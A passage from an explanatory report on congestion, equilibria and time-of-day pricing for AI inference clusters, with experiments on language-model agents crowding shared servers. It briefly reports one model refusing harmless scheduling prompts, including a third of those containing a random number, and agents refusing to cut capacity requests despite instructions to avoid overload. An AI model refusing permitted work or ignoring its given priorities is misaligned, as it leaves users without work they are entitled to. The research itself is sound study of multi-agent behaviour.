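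Spare capacity is a crude but reliable remedy. Roughgarden cites an earlier theorem, proved with Éva Tardos, which implies that doubling every server's capacity reduces total delay under selfish choice at least as much as optimal routing would. In *Over-Provisioning and Atomic Selfish Routing*, Roughgarden (2016) uses a bound of this kind to justify the common practice of building networks with more capacity than they need.

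### Refusals and other steps in cost

Many services refuse requests beyond a certain load instead of letting the queue grow. An agent's cost is then flat up to the limit and jumps there, which can create many equilibria. Suppose two hours each have room for 100 jobs, and 120 agents have one job each. Every split from 60–60 to 100–20 is an equilibrium, because no job is delayed or refused. The price of anarchy for delay is 1, but the peak ratio can reach 100/60, or about 1.67. The operator may not care as long as every job fits, but would buy too much capacity for the next cluster if it treated the peak of 100 as necessary.

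If all jobs are the same size, a pure equilibrium always exists, even when the cost function has steps. *Routing Games* (2007), a textbook chapter, proves this for cost functions of any shape, including falling ones. The proof adapts the one for load balancing. For each slot, it adds up the cost an agent would face as the first user, the second, and so on up to the current load. The total across all slots falls whenever an agent gains by moving, so agents that make such moves one at a time can never return to an earlier assignment and must eventually reach an equilibrium.

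With jobs of different sizes, they can. Suppose a small job has size 1, a large job has size 2, and each needs two slots at once. The small job can use A and B, or C and D. The large one can use A and C, or B and D. Slots A and D each delay their jobs by two hours once the slot's load reaches 2. Slots B and C each delay their jobs by one hour once the slot's load reaches 3. An agent's cost is the sum of the delays in its two slots.

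1. The small job starts in A and B, and the large one in A and C. They meet in A, which delays the small job by two hours. It moves to C and D, where it loses only one hour.
2. The large job now loses two hours in A and one in C. It moves to B and D, where it loses two in total.
3. They now meet in D, so the small job loses two hours and moves back to A and B, where it loses one.
4. The large job again loses three hours and moves back to A and C, which restores the starting position.

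None of the four arrangements is stable, so there is no pure equilibrium.

Training runs are also a problem because many of them need all their GPUs at the same time. Suppose a cluster has 100 GPUs, small jobs use 40 of them in every hour of the day, and a training run needs 64 GPUs for one hour. The run never fits, even though 60% of the cluster is idle. Moving four GPUs' worth of small jobs out of one hour would make room, but the agents running those jobs have no reason to move them because the jobs already run without delay.

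The peak ratio is misleading here. The selfish peak is 40 GPUs, while any schedule that includes the training run peaks at 64 or more, so the ratio is below 1 only because the training run never ran. Comparisons of peak load should therefore also count refused work. Georgiou also cites research showing that a widely used fair-sharing rule for clusters fails for machine learning, partly because of all-or-nothing jobs like this training run.

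### Georgiou's three games and the change at 128 requests

Georgiou models Dynamo as three linked games:

- **Dividing the GPUs.** The prefill and decoding pools compete for a fixed number of GPUs. At equilibrium, one more GPU would reduce missed latency targets equally in either pool. That gives prefill too few GPUs, because decoding also depends on how fast prefill delivers its results.
- **Keeping cached results.** Each server decides what to store. The choice is harmless while memory has room, but when it is full, discarding one request's results forces a server to compute them again.
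- **Choosing a server.** Requests avoid crowded servers but benefit from cached text. If the benefit differs between requests, nobody has proved in general that a pure equilibrium exists.

The experiments kept the division of GPUs fixed and never filled the cache memory, so they mainly tested the choice of server. A central router made that choice. Georgiou treats this as equivalent to agents choosing for themselves because the router sends each request to the server that is best for that request at the time.

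Georgiou's ratio also differs from the classical price of anarchy. It divides the total observed latency by the lowest total that the same requests could have had on other servers. Georgiou calculates that lowest total from a formula with assumed constants that were not fitted to the hardware. A value of 19 therefore doesn't mean that the system is 19 times worse than optimal, though changes in the value may still be informative.

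Georgiou tested the 340-billion-parameter model and Llama-3.1-70B. Every set-up had one prefill worker, a group of GPUs that together run one copy of the model.

| Model and number of decoding workers | Estimate below saturation | At 128 requests | Highest |
|---|---|---|---|
| 340 billion parameters, 2 workers | about 19 | 27.9 | 284 |
| 70 billion parameters, 2 workers | 6 to 8 | 17.6 | 199 |
| 70 billion parameters, 5 workers | about 15 | 57.3 | 309 |

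The estimate was steady at moderate loads and rose sharply at 128 requests in all three set-ups. The true threshold could be lower, because the next-lowest load tested was 96 requests or fewer. Both models may have changed at the same point because all the set-ups had a single prefill worker and prompts of the same length.

Most of the rise probably has little to do with how the router chose servers. Georgiou applied several routing rules, including random choice, to the same cost formula, and they generally came within about 10% of the optimum. The large estimates mainly reflect queues, and choosing different decoding workers cannot make up for a shortage of prefill capacity.

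Georgiou also built a controller that changes the routing rule when waits grow. The router normally picks the server with the best score, which can send many requests to the same warm cache. Near saturation, the controller makes the router choose servers at random, favoring those with better scores. In a test where load jumped from 32 to 128 requests and back, the estimate during the busy phase fell from 66.4 to 21.5 for the smaller model with five decoding workers, and throughput fell by 13%. For the larger model, the estimate fell from 33.2 to 25.8 and the wait for the first token fell from 28.3 seconds to 5.9, but throughput fell by 36%. Each figure is an average of three runs.

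At least for the larger model, a lighter load probably explains part of the improvement. After the switch, 99% of requests waited less than about a second for the first token, and even the longest answers finished less than six seconds after that. At that speed, a system with 128 requests in progress would have completed about 19 per second. It averaged only 11.6 over the busy phase, so the number in progress after the switch must have been well below 128. That lighter load would have shortened waits under any routing rule.

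### Which earlier theorems still apply

When users split a fixed cost, the theorems on hourly billing no longer apply, because they assume that the unit price rises with load. The load-balancing bounds fail too, because agents prefer fuller slots. Daily billing keeps part of its advantage because every user still wants the lowest total cost. The planner's schedule is therefore still an equilibrium, but it may not be the only one. In the example with 20 agents, the 20–0 split is also an equilibrium under daily billing.

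Queueing delay affects the theory less. While load is below capacity, the price rises with load and is convex, so hourly billing still has exactly one equilibrium when users can divide their load finely. The constants for linear prices, such as 1.5 and 4/3, no longer apply. The bounds on the peak still hold for identical slots, because the slot with the shortest delay also has the lowest load. But this requires agents to notice differences in delay, and in Georgiou's test those differences were small below saturation.

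When servers have fixed capacity and can refuse jobs, a pure equilibrium still exists for equal jobs, but the bounds on its peak load fail wherever cost is flat. Gaitonde and Tardos's capacity results remain useful because refused jobs return in their model and agents don't have to reach an equilibrium. Those results don't cover training runs that need many servers at once.

The calculations for agents that choose at random or choose alike still hold under all of these changes, because they are based on job counts and do not depend on the cost function. But they assume that the service accepts every job, and the 1.9-fold peak caused by 10% of agents choosing alike would overload a server that normally runs at 60% of capacity.

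## Observations of deployed services: what prices and limits tell an agent

An agent cannot see the queues and batches inside a provider's servers. It sees a price list, some usage limits and its own delays. In the household models, the price tells users what they need to know about crowding. That works only under four conditions:

1. The price differs between slots.
2. It rises with the total load in a slot.
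3. Users know it, or can predict it, before they choose.
4. Whoever chooses the slot pays it.

Daily billing does not require the first two conditions, but none of the terms below use it. The terms that AI providers offered in late 2026 meet some of these conditions, but rarely the second.

### Prices for speed and for patience

He and colleagues describe billing by the token as ubiquitous, and the standard price is usually the same at every hour. Anthropic, for example, charges $50 per million output tokens for its model Claude Mythos 5.1, or half that for batch processing. OpenAI's *Flagship models*, a price list, has a longer menu for GPT-6.2 Astra:

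| Service | Price per million output tokens |
|---|---|
| Ultrafast (until the end of February 2027) | $120 |
| Fast mode | $80 |
| Standard | $40 |
| Background, done within 2 hours | $28 |
| Background, done within 8 hours | $24 |
| Batch, done within 24 hours | $20 |

The most expensive service costs six times as much as the cheapest. Customers pay more for speed and less if they are willing to wait, but each price is the same at all hours, so they pay nothing extra for using a service at a busy time.

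McDougall and Sankaralingam offer a reason for such menus. In their model of a single seller, impatient customers choose the fast tier and patient ones the slow tier, so the seller doesn't need to know who is impatient. When hardware costs are a large part of what a request is worth, two tiers earn the seller 26–66% more profit than the best single tier. The model also supports a price per token with no discount for large customers. But it leaves out queueing, so it gives no reason for charging the same at busy and quiet hours.

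The discounts for waiting let the provider do some of the scheduling. With a 24-hour batch, OpenAI can wait for the quietest part of the day, whenever the customer submits the work. An eight-hour window may not include that period. If a customer submits a job at 9 a.m., OpenAI has to finish it by 5 p.m., and the customer would save nothing by submitting it in the evening instead. OpenAI cancels any part of a batch that is unfinished after 24 hours and charges only for the completed part, so the batch deadline is not a guarantee.

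### What happens when the service is full

Some cheap tiers respond to load by refusing requests. Google's *Flex inference* describes a half-price tier that runs on spare off-peak capacity, with a target response time of 15 minutes or less. Google may drop Flex requests to make room when standard traffic spikes.

An agent can treat a refusal as a sign of crowding and wait. Google's sample code for developers tries the cheap tier three times, with pauses of only 5 and 10 seconds, and then sends the request at full price. An agent running this code puts its request back into the busy service after about 15 seconds of waiting, even if the job could have waited until night. The pauses have no random element, so agents refused at the same moment will tend to retry together.

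When OpenAI refuses a request on its Flex tier, the user can either wait longer or retry at the standard price. OpenAI is now phasing out that tier.

Customers can also pay more to avoid the crowding. Google charges 75–100% more for priority requests and promises in *New ways to balance cost and reliability in the Gemini API* not to drop them even at peak times. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* lists Fast mode at twice the standard rate, and Anthropic's *Claude Platform* lists a similar service at twice its own standard rate.

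According to OpenAI's *Fast mode FAQ*, if Fast mode is performing badly and one customer's traffic is rising too quickly, OpenAI may process some of that customer's requests at standard speed and charge the standard rate, which is half the Fast mode rate. The price of a request can therefore fall when the service is busy, whereas the household results depend on a price that rises. The customer learns which rate applied only from the response.

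### Limits and budgets

Subscriptions charge nothing extra for each token until the user reaches a limit. OpenAI's subscriptions for its coding agent Codex, for example, include usage up to five-hour and weekly limits. This resembles the cost steps described for services that refuse requests, except that the step depends on the user's own consumption, so a subscriber can reach the limit when the cluster is idle or stay below it when the cluster is saturated.

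Rate limits have the same weakness. They cap each customer's requests or tokens per period, so an agent below its cap learns nothing about how busy the cluster is. Agents on the same account can also use up one another's allowance. OpenAI, for instance, combines traffic from all of a customer's projects when it checks the growth rate of Fast mode traffic.

An organisation can charge usage to an internal budget instead of billing its users. At Berkeley Lab, an American research laboratory, staff reach commercial models through a gateway called CBorg, which charges each request to an API budget. Adding "-flex" to the name of an eligible OpenAI model halves the charge, but answers are slower and requests are occasionally refused.

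The table compares all these terms with the four conditions. It also includes peak and off-peak prices, which DeepSeek uses.

| Terms | Differs by slot? | Rises with total load? | Known beforehand? | Paid by whoever chooses? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard token price | No | No | Yes | Only if the agent's user pays the bill |
| Subscription | Rarely | No | Mostly | Partly, through less use later |
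| Batch and background discounts | No | No | Yes | The provider chooses the hour |
| Flexible tier | Price no, refusals yes | Price no, refusals yes | Price yes, refusals no | The user bears the wait |
| Fast or priority tier | No | No, and it may fall | Only the maximum | Only if the agent's user pays the bill |
| Peak and off-peak prices | Yes | No | Yes | Not if a reseller charges one rate |
| Rate limit | No | No | The cap, yes | All agents on the account share it |
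| Berkeley Lab's budget | No | No | Yes | Yes, if the budget is the user's own |

No row has a plain "yes" in the total load column. The closest match may be Google's internal marketplace for training capacity, which Lin and colleagues mention. It has dynamic prices but isn't open to outside customers.

### Anthropic's peak hours, March to May 2026

For nearly eight weeks in 2026, Anthropic's subscription limits depended on the hour. Anthropic first rewarded off-peak use. From 13 to 28 March, it doubled the usual five-hour limit for users of most plans, except on weekdays between 5 and 11 a.m. Pacific time (8 a.m. to 2 p.m. on the American East Coast and noon to 6 p.m. in Britain). The extra use did not count towards weekly limits (*Claude March 2026 usage promotion*, 2026).

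Anthropic added a penalty before the reward had ended. On 27 March the technology site PiunikaWeb (2026) reported that users on the free, Pro and Max plans were now using up their five-hour limits faster during the same weekday hours. Weekly limits stayed the same. An Anthropic employee had explained the change on X after days of complaints. He expected about 7% of users to hit limits they would not have hit before, but only around 2% of those on the Max 20x plan.

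The promotion's terms said that limits would return to standard levels "at all hours" after 28 March. But the peak rule stayed in place until 6 May, the removal date given in Axios' *Anthropic will get compute capacity from SpaceX* (2026). Anthropic's *Higher usage limits for Claude and a compute deal with SpaceX* announces the removal only for Pro and Max accounts using Claude Code, the company's coding agent. It doesn't mention the free plan or Claude's other apps.

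These limits varied by time slot on a fixed schedule, not in response to load. They also gave most users little reason to move work out of the busy hours, because someone who never reached the five-hour limit lost nothing by working then, even under the peak rule. The 7% of users who hit new limits may well have produced much more than 7% of the load, so the rule could still have affected peak load.

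Anthropic's announcement includes no figures for the effect on load. Comparing traffic before and after the peak rule was dropped would not isolate that effect, because the company doubled Claude Code's five-hour limits the same day and expected more than 220,000 additional GPUs within a month. Demand was probably growing fast as well. On OpenRouter, a platform that offers many companies' models, weekly use rose from 0.4 trillion tokens in December 2024 to 27 trillion in March 2026, according to He and colleagues, an average increase of about a third every month.

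### DeepSeek's off-peak prices

DeepSeek, a Chinese developer of low-cost models, has varied its prices by time of day. Reuters' *China's Deepseek cuts off-peak pricing by up to 75%* (2025) describes an early version of this pricing from February 2025. Between 00:30 and 08:30 Beijing time, developers paid 75% less for the R1 model and 50% less for V3.

In August 2026 the company introduced a different scheme for its V4 models, with off-peak rates set at half the peak rates (DeepSeek, 2026). TechNode lists the peak hours as 9 a.m. to noon and 2 to 6 p.m. Beijing time. A million output tokens from V4-Pro cost 27 yuan in those hours and 13.5 yuan at other times. Within a week DeepSeek extended the off-peak rate to the whole weekend, according to The Standard.

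DeepSeek originally planned something closer to a pure surcharge. The Next Web (2026) reported in July that peak prices would double while off-peak prices stayed the same, and attributed the change to a shortage of GPUs when many customers use the service at once. Forkast (2026) quotes DeepSeek's own reason as "better distribution of resources and to enhance service stability." But in August both peak and off-peak prices rose. Fortune (2026) reported that the new peak rates were more than four times the existing ones, so even the off-peak rates more than doubled.

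Customers therefore gained a reason to move work to quiet hours and, at the same time, a reason to send less work at any hour or to use a competitor. A fall in DeepSeek's afternoon peak after August would not by itself show that agents had moved their jobs to the evening.

The scheme meets more of the four conditions than a flat price does. Prices differ by slot, customers know them in advance, and those who buy directly from DeepSeek pay them. But each slot's price is fixed, so the 3 p.m. price is the same whether the servers are half empty or saturated, and the 7 p.m. price stays low however many jobs arrive. Some households have off-peak electricity contracts that work the same way.

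### What a load trace can reveal

The peak hours that providers choose are indirect evidence of when they are busy. DeepSeek's peak hours exclude noon to 2 p.m., presumably because demand drops when office workers have lunch. Anthropic's covered the hours when both Europeans and Americans are at work. Both choices suggest that human working hours still shaped the load in 2026, even though agents use far more tokens per task than a simple chat does.

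A trace, a record of the requests a service received over time, gives more direct evidence. The *SageServe* data, for example, show the daily cycle in interactive traffic. But separating interactive requests from batch requests does not separate people from agents, because a coding agent sends requests that need quick answers when its user is waiting for the result.

Even a complete trace would not reveal the peak ratio. Suppose a service has a load of 150 in each of DeepSeek's seven peak hours and 100 in each of the other 17. The average is about 115, so the peak is 1.31 times the average. The peak ratio then depends on how much of the work could have moved:

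- If none of it could, nobody could have lowered the peak, and the ratio is 1.
- If a fifth of the work in the busy hours could have moved anywhere in the day, a planner could have cut the peak to 120, and the ratio is 1.25.
- If all of it could, the ratio is 1.31.

The peak-to-average figure is thus an upper limit on the peak ratio, as long as the work has to be done on the same day. Calculating the ratio requires every job's deadline, which perhaps only the job's owner knows. None of the providers discussed here has published a coordinated optimum for its service, so the price of anarchy can't be calculated from its traffic peaks alone. Traces can also understate demand, since a service that refuses requests at busy times may record only the work it accepted.

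### Who pays and who chooses

A price that meets the first three conditions still has no effect if the agent has no reason to act on it. People usually ask an agent to fix a bug or summarise some files without mentioning cost. Unless the user or developer tells it to limit cost, an agent that starts work at the busiest hour is still following its instructions.

Often the person who has to wait isn't the one who saves money. Suppose an agent writes a million tokens with DeepSeek's V4-Pro. Starting at 6 p.m. instead of 2 p.m. saves 13.5 yuan, or about two US dollars. If a team of 20 splits the bill equally, the person who waits four hours for the result saves about ten cents. Few people would wait that long to save ten cents during a working day, though they might if the job only has to be ready by morning.

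In other cases the price signal never reaches the customer. APIYI, which resells access to DeepSeek's models, announced in *DeepSeek is switching to peak/off-peak billing* (2026) that it will charge the peak rate at all times. Its customers would save nothing by moving work to the night, even though DeepSeek's own price halves then. The cloud platform CloudBase passes on both rates, according to its *Notice on DeepSeek-V4 Series Model Price Adjustment* (2026). Two agents could therefore run the same model on the same evening, and only one would have a reason to wait for the off-peak rate.

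Companies that send their requests through a gateway can at least record the price difference. LiteLLM, one such gateway, can store a provider's off-peak hours by time and weekday so that it calculates costs correctly. But a cost report at the end of the month arrives after the jobs have run. To move a job to off-peak hours, an agent needs the price before it starts and permission to delay.

### When agents do follow the price

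With that permission, agents could respond to prices far more readily than households do. A household has to buy a timer or remember to start the washing machine late, whereas a developer can add one instruction, such as "run this after 6 p.m. Beijing time", to thousands of jobs at once, and agents can run at night as easily as during the day. The weak response one might expect from people is therefore a poor guide to how agents would respond once their users cared about the bill.

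The trouble is that the same instruction can produce synchronised choice and, as with household tariffs, a rebound peak. In the example with loads of 150 and 100, suppose agents hold back a fifth of the work in the peak hours and release it as soon as the price drops. If the released jobs all run within an hour, the day looks like this:

| Hours (Beijing time) | Load before | Load after |
|---|---|---|
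| 9 a.m. to noon | 150 | 120 |
| Noon to 1 p.m. | 100 | 190 |
| 1 to 2 p.m. | 100 | 100 |
| 2 to 6 p.m. | 150 | 120 |
| 6 to 7 p.m. | 100 | 220 |
| All other hours | 100 | 100 |

Every agent has saved money, but the peak has risen from 150 to 220. A planner could have moved the same jobs and reached a peak of 120, so the peak ratio has risen from 1.25 to 1.83. Delaying just over 8% of the work is enough to make the hour after 6 p.m. busier than the old peak.

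Off-peak tokens cost the same at 6 p.m. as at midnight, so an agent saves nothing more by waiting past 6 p.m. If the agents instead picked random start times between 6 p.m. and 9 a.m., the 120 units held back in the afternoon would add only 8 units to each hour. Agents might do this to avoid delays, if the delays are long enough for them to notice.

An operator could also let the released jobs queue for a while, since their owners have already shown that they can wait. But under DeepSeek's pricing, the operator can't tell which requests those are, because a summary that an agent has held back since 2 p.m. looks the same as a question that somebody types at 6:01. With OpenAI's background discounts, the customer states how long the job can wait, so the provider can spread such jobs over the whole window.

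## Experiments with language-model agents that share limited capacity

The size of a rebound peak depends on how many agents make the same choice. Several research groups measured this in 2026 by giving language-model agents a small shared resource and counting how many tried to use it at once. The agents often crowded the resource, and in the best-controlled experiment all five models did worse than if they had decided by coin toss.

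### Nine agents and two servers

The nine agents that crowded onto the larger of two servers were among sixteen in a four-round experiment by Ezaki and colleagues. Each agent had one job to run, and in each round it could send the job to server A, send it to server B or wait. When a server received more requests than it had room for, it filled its places at random. Server A had room for six jobs per round and server B for two, but A was down for the first two rounds. The agents' status report was always two rounds old, so it still showed A as down after A had recovered.

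A program made all the choices in the first three rounds so that every group would start the last round in the same position. Nine jobs were then left for the last round, which had room for eight. The agents knew both capacities and that sixteen jobs had started, but not that nine remained. They were told to finish their own jobs. They could also read that one job had just succeeded on A, which proved that A was working, because under the rules A would not fail again after recovering.

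How many jobs finish depends on how the nine agents choose:

- A planner would send seven jobs to A and two to B, and eight would finish. Every pure equilibrium has the same split.
- If all the agents pick A with the same probability, the best probability is 74%, and an average of 7.40 jobs finish.
- In the mixed equilibrium where all the agents use the same probability, they pick A 81% of the time, and 7.29 jobs finish.
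- If each agent tosses a fair coin, 6.37 jobs finish.

The five models, each tested in 24 groups of nine, fell short of all these figures:

| Model | Requests to A, out of 216 | Average jobs finished |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Luna | 215 | 6.04 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 216 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 216 | 6.00 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 212 (it refused to answer the other 4) | 6.00 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 69 | 4.88 |

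Four models sent nearly every job to the server they had just read about. Gemini sent two-thirds of its jobs to the smaller server, for unclear reasons. No model reached 7.40 finished jobs even without the news that A was working, so the news alone does not explain the loss. Sol, for example, finished only 2.12 jobs without it.

All nine agents in a group received the same prompt and therefore had the same probability of picking A. They could not see each other's choices, so they could not copy one another. Ezaki and colleagues estimated this probability for 72 versions of the test and assumed that agents chose independently. In the versions where choices varied at all, this method predicted the average number of finished jobs with a typical error of about 0.06.

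Crowding of this kind does not show up as correlation. If every agent picks server A with a probability close to 1, nearly every job goes to A in every run, so the load has almost no run-to-run variation to correlate.

The layout of the status report also affected the results. With a compact report, Luna sent 74% of its jobs to A and finished 7.33 jobs, close to the best that independent agents can do. With a longer report that gave each server its own timestamp, it sent 98% to A and finished 6.17. The good result with the compact report was probably luck. In a repeat, telling Luna that nine agents remained raised the share it sent to A from 71% to 92% with the compact report, but lowered it from 100% to 80% with the longer one.

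### One number per group, or one per agent

Sol and Gemini did much better when each agent's prompt included a different random number. Sol's average rose from 6.00 to 7.38 jobs and Gemini's from 4.88 to 7.42. The prompt did not explain what the number was for, although its label, "private_draw", may have been a hint.

The number might have helped just by being in the prompt. To test this, Ezaki and colleagues drew 24 random numbers and ran two versions of the experiment, giving the nine agents in each group the same number in one version and nine different numbers in the other. Across all the groups, both versions used exactly the same set of prompts, so only the grouping differed.

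| Average jobs finished | No number | Same number for the group | Different numbers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.1 Sol | 6.00 | 5.12 | 7.25 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash-Lite | 5.04 | 5.50 | 7.25 |
| Claude Haiku 5.5 | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.00 |
| GPT-6 Luna | 6.00 | 6.00 | 6.17 |

With a common number, Sol sent 74% of its jobs to A, which is the ideal share for independent agents. But agents in the same group tended to make the same choice, with a correlation of more than 0.8. In 17 of the 24 groups every job went to A, and in the other seven most jobs went to B, which had room for only two. With different numbers, nine groups finished all eight jobs, compared with none when the number was common. The share going to A was almost the same, at 73%, so an operator who checked only the average share would have missed the improvement.

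Sol seems to have used the number as a threshold. In a related test, it never chose B when the number was below 0.7, but chose B in 44 of 66 cases when the number was higher. Haiku ignored the numbers completely, and Luna almost completely ignored them. Opus refused a third of the requests that contained a number.

Haiku did spread out when an explicit rule sent agents with a number below 0.22 to B and everyone else to A. Haiku and Sol followed the rule every time and finished 7.46 jobs on average. They fell short of eight because the count of low numbers varies by chance from group to group. A weaker rule, which told only the agents with low numbers what to do, reduced Luna's average from 6.25 jobs to 5.25 in one test, because more than half of the agents that were free to choose also picked B.

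Random numbers, like random choice in general, should work better in larger groups. But the share of agents that picks each server also has to match that server's capacity. Sol's threshold happened to suit capacities of six and two, and Ezaki and colleagues did not test whether the threshold would change for other capacities.

### What agents see of the load

The load-balancing theorems assume that agents can see the load, and an operator could easily show it to them. Ezaki and colleagues tried showing the load to sixteen Luna agents, with both servers working from the start. After each round, the agents could see how many requests each server had received and rejected.

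All 12 groups then did the same thing. In the first round, all sixteen agents chose A, and six jobs finished. The other ten agents saw that B had been idle and moved there, where two jobs finished. The remaining eight went back to A, which left two jobs for the fourth round. The average job waited 1.25 rounds. When the agents could not see the counts, most of those that failed at A tried it again, and the average wait fell to 0.83 rounds. A planner would have filled both servers in the first two rounds, for an average wait of 0.5 rounds.

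The household schemes prevent this back-and-forth by letting only one household move at a time. Hiding the load does not always help, however, because agents could see from the same counts that A was working again after it had been down. In one version of that test, showing the counts cut Haiku's missed deadlines from 74% to 20%.

A warning about the crowd can also backfire. In *Warned alike, AI agents avoid the less-crowded road while people take it* (2026), the same researchers had agents choose repeatedly between two identical roads, each of which slowed as it got more drivers. They warned the agents that other drivers might follow the same advice. The agents all drew the same conclusion and avoided the road that had been less crowded, so the congestion continued. Average travel time would understate the peak, because under the experiment's formula a 70–30 split puts 40% more drivers on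 the busier road than an even split but makes the average trip only 11% longer.

The format of the information may matter as much as its content. Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026), in *How a shared state is described determines whether AI agents synchronize*, placed 17 agents on a circle. Each agent read a description of where the others were, then moved forward, moved back or stayed. With GPT-5.4 mini, the agents bunched together in all 12 runs in which moving towards one another was possible if they read a few summary statistics, but never if they read a histogram. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the result was reversed when each move was large, and the agents bunched together in every run with a histogram and in none with summary statistics. These agents had no jobs, capacity limit or goal, so the experiment cannot show how often agents would crowd a cluster. But it suggests that operators should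 test a load display with several models before relying on it.

### When crowding costs nothing

Crowding wastes capacity only if jobs run out of time or room. Ezaki and colleagues varied the last round of the two-server test to check this. Haiku sent every job to A in all the versions:

| Version | Most that could finish | Finished by Haiku |
|---|---|---|
| Nine jobs, one round left | 8 | 6 |
| A has room for three instead of six | 5 | 3 |
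| Six jobs instead of nine | 6 | 6 |
| Two rounds left instead of one | 9 | 9 |

With two rounds left, A ran six of the nine jobs in the first and the other three in the second. No job missed its deadline, even though B was idle and A received 50% more requests than it could take. A cluster with little other work overnight could absorb a surge of overnight jobs in the same way, if agents keep trying after being refused.

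When capacity was short, information that A worked could reduce the number of jobs finished. When A's capacity was cut to three, Luna finished 3.75 jobs with that information and 4.71 without it.

### Agents that choose by identifier

Most computing jobs already carry an identifier, and some models base unrelated choices on such identifiers. In *Shared and structured inputs undermine collective random choice by reasoning AI agents*, Ezaki, Imura and Nishinari (2026) asked groups of four agents to decide separately whether to take part in an activity. The target was for one-third of agents to take part, and the whole group lost more the further it was from that target. Each prompt also contained a long random identifier.

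GPT-6 Sol and Gemini 3.8 Flash tended to treat the identifier as a number and take part if it fell in the lowest third of the possible range. When each agent had its own identifier, this worked slightly better than independent random choice. When all four agents had the same identifier, they all made the same choice in 91% of Sol's groups and 88% of Gemini's, compared with about 20% for independent choice. Their losses were more than three times as high as with independent choice, and higher than if no agent had ever taken part.

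Distinct identifiers can fail too. UUIDv7, a common format, starts with the time of creation, so all UUIDv7 identifiers created in 2026 fall in the lowest 1% of the range. With these identifiers, Sol's agents took part 95% of the time and Gemini's 93%. If agents used the same kind of rule to divide jobs among ten time slots, they would all pick the first slot.

Ezaki and colleagues also told the agents to choose randomly and independently. With a shared identifier, 61% of Sol's groups and 69% of Gemini's were still unanimous, compared with the 18% and 40% that independent choice would have produced. Giving each agent its own random number worked much better. In all 768 answers, Sol, Gemini and Luna took part exactly when the number was below one-third.

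Mixing models does not guarantee varied decisions either. When shown the same identifier, Sol and the Gemini models made the same decision in 91–95% of cases, compared with 53% for independent choice. The researchers did not test mixed groups, but agents from two companies could apparently act as one bloc.

### Older models in the El Farol game

In *Three AI-agents walk into a bar*, Mori and Johnson ran 43 experiments of 30 to 100 rounds on models that are now old, including GPT-3.5, GPT-4 Turbo, Claude 3 Haiku and Claude Sonnet 4.5. In each round, three or four agents decided whether to request a unit of a resource with a capacity of one or two units. The agents knew the capacity, the number of players and recent attendance, and their goal was to win as many rounds as possible. Many also had a personality, such as cautious or optimistic.

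With four agents and two units, the larger models overloaded the resource in 72.5% of rounds and the smaller ones in 53.8%. If each agent made requests at random with probability *C*/*N*, overload would occur in 31.25% of rounds. With three agents and one unit, a group of cautious agents caused overload in 25% of rounds and a group of optimists in 89%, compared with 25.9% for random requests. Personality had a very large effect, and the runs with larger and smaller models may have had different mixes of personalities. They may also have differed in how the researchers added randomness, which in some runs meant reversing 15% of the agents' decisions. The gap between larger and smaller models is therefore weak evidence that more capable agents cause more overload.

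The optimists' results also show that correlation can be misleading. They scored about 2.98 on a scale from 1 for identical behaviour to 3 for uncorrelated behaviour, even though all three requested capacity in most rounds. The score reflected only the few rounds when one of them did not.

The random rule is a hard benchmark for selfish agents to match. In the equilibrium where four agents sharing two units all request with the same probability, each requests 65% of the time and overload occurs in 57% of rounds. The smaller models did slightly better than that and the larger ones did worse. In another equilibrium, three agents always request and the fourth never does, so every round is overloaded. The three lose, but any one of them that stopped would lose too, because staying out wins only during an overload and two requests don't cause one. Even constant overload would therefore not prove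 that the agents were choosing badly for themselves.

Payoffs largely determine how much overload to expect. In the version used by *Steering Emergent Behavior in Multi-Agent LLM Systems via Information Networks* (2026), going to the bar earns 10 if fewer than 70% of agents attend and loses 2 otherwise, while staying home earns 1. Going has the higher expected payoff when the chance of overcrowding is below 75%. At the mixed equilibrium, the two choices have equal expected payoffs, so a large group would overcrowd the bar about three-quarters of the time.

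Johnson tested seven agents that ran on six still older and much smaller models, with 124 million to 410 million parameters. Each model predicted the next attendance figure from recent ones, and a program turned the prediction into a probability of requesting a unit. The models were not given the capacity. Independent random choice caused the least overload when the resource had room for less than about half of the agents. With more room, varied agents that adjusted their behaviour did better, and overload fell almost to zero. Some of that improvement came from using less of the resource. When these agents also formed groups, only about three or four of the seven requested a unit even when more were available. The capacity at which the adjusting agents began to do better than random choice depends on the rules of Johnson's program as well as on the models, so it is a poor guide to how current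 agents would behave.

### When asking for more pays

In the two-server test, an agent could help itself by leaving the crowd, but in *Emergent Risks in Generative Multi-Agent Systems*, Huang, Jiang and colleagues (2026) studied a case where agents gain by adding to it. Five agents shared a 20-teraflop server, and each requested between 2 and 8 teraflops in each of five rounds. If the requests totaled more than 20 teraflops, the server multiplied each one by (20 ÷ total)².

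Huang and colleagues tried three sets of instructions: one prioritized the quality of the agent's own work, one prioritized avoiding overload, and one gave both goals without ranking them. Overload was worst when the agents prioritized their own work, but none of the instructions eliminated it. Some agents refused to request less capacity even though they received a report on the allocations after every round.

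This is unsurprising given the server's rule. If all five agents request 4 teraflops, each gets 4. If one requests 8 instead, it gets about 5.6 and the others get 2.8 each. An agent that cares only about its own share does best by requesting 8 whatever the others do, so the only equilibrium is for all of them to request 8. Demand is then twice the server's capacity of 20 teraflops, and the server delivers only 10, or 2 per agent. That is the least it can deliver under any allowed set of requests. Better information would not help purely selfish agents, because each would still get less computing power by requesting less.

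### What the experiments measure

The experiments differ in whether an agent could have helped itself by avoiding the crowd, and therefore in what a bad result means.

| Experiment | What agents knew | Could one agent gain by avoiding the crowd? | Result compared with equilibrium | Measure |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two servers, nine jobs | Capacities, but not the number of jobs left | Yes | Worse | Unused capacity |
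| Four agents with identifiers | Target share | Yes, by reducing the group's loss | Worse in unanimous groups | Distance from the target |
| El Farol, three or four agents | Capacity, number of agents, recent attendance | Only if the others overload the resource anyway | Within the range of equilibria | Overload frequency |
| Seven agents with small models | Recent attendance | Only if the others overload the resource anyway | Within the range of equilibria | Overload frequency |
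| Five agents on one server | Capacity, throttling rule, past allocations | No | Could not be worse | Computing power lost |

The two-server test is the clearest case of agents with separate interests doing worse than they would at equilibrium.

None of these experiments measured the peak ratio of a real cluster, but the two-server results are enough to calculate one for that small game. Because the servers differ in size, load here means requests divided by capacity. Nine requests to A are 1.5 times its capacity, and the planner's seven are 1.17 times, so the peak ratio is about 1.3. Gemini's groups sent an average of six requests to B, about three times its capacity, so their ratio is about 2.6. They finished only about one job fewer than the other models' groups, but their peak ratio was twice as high.

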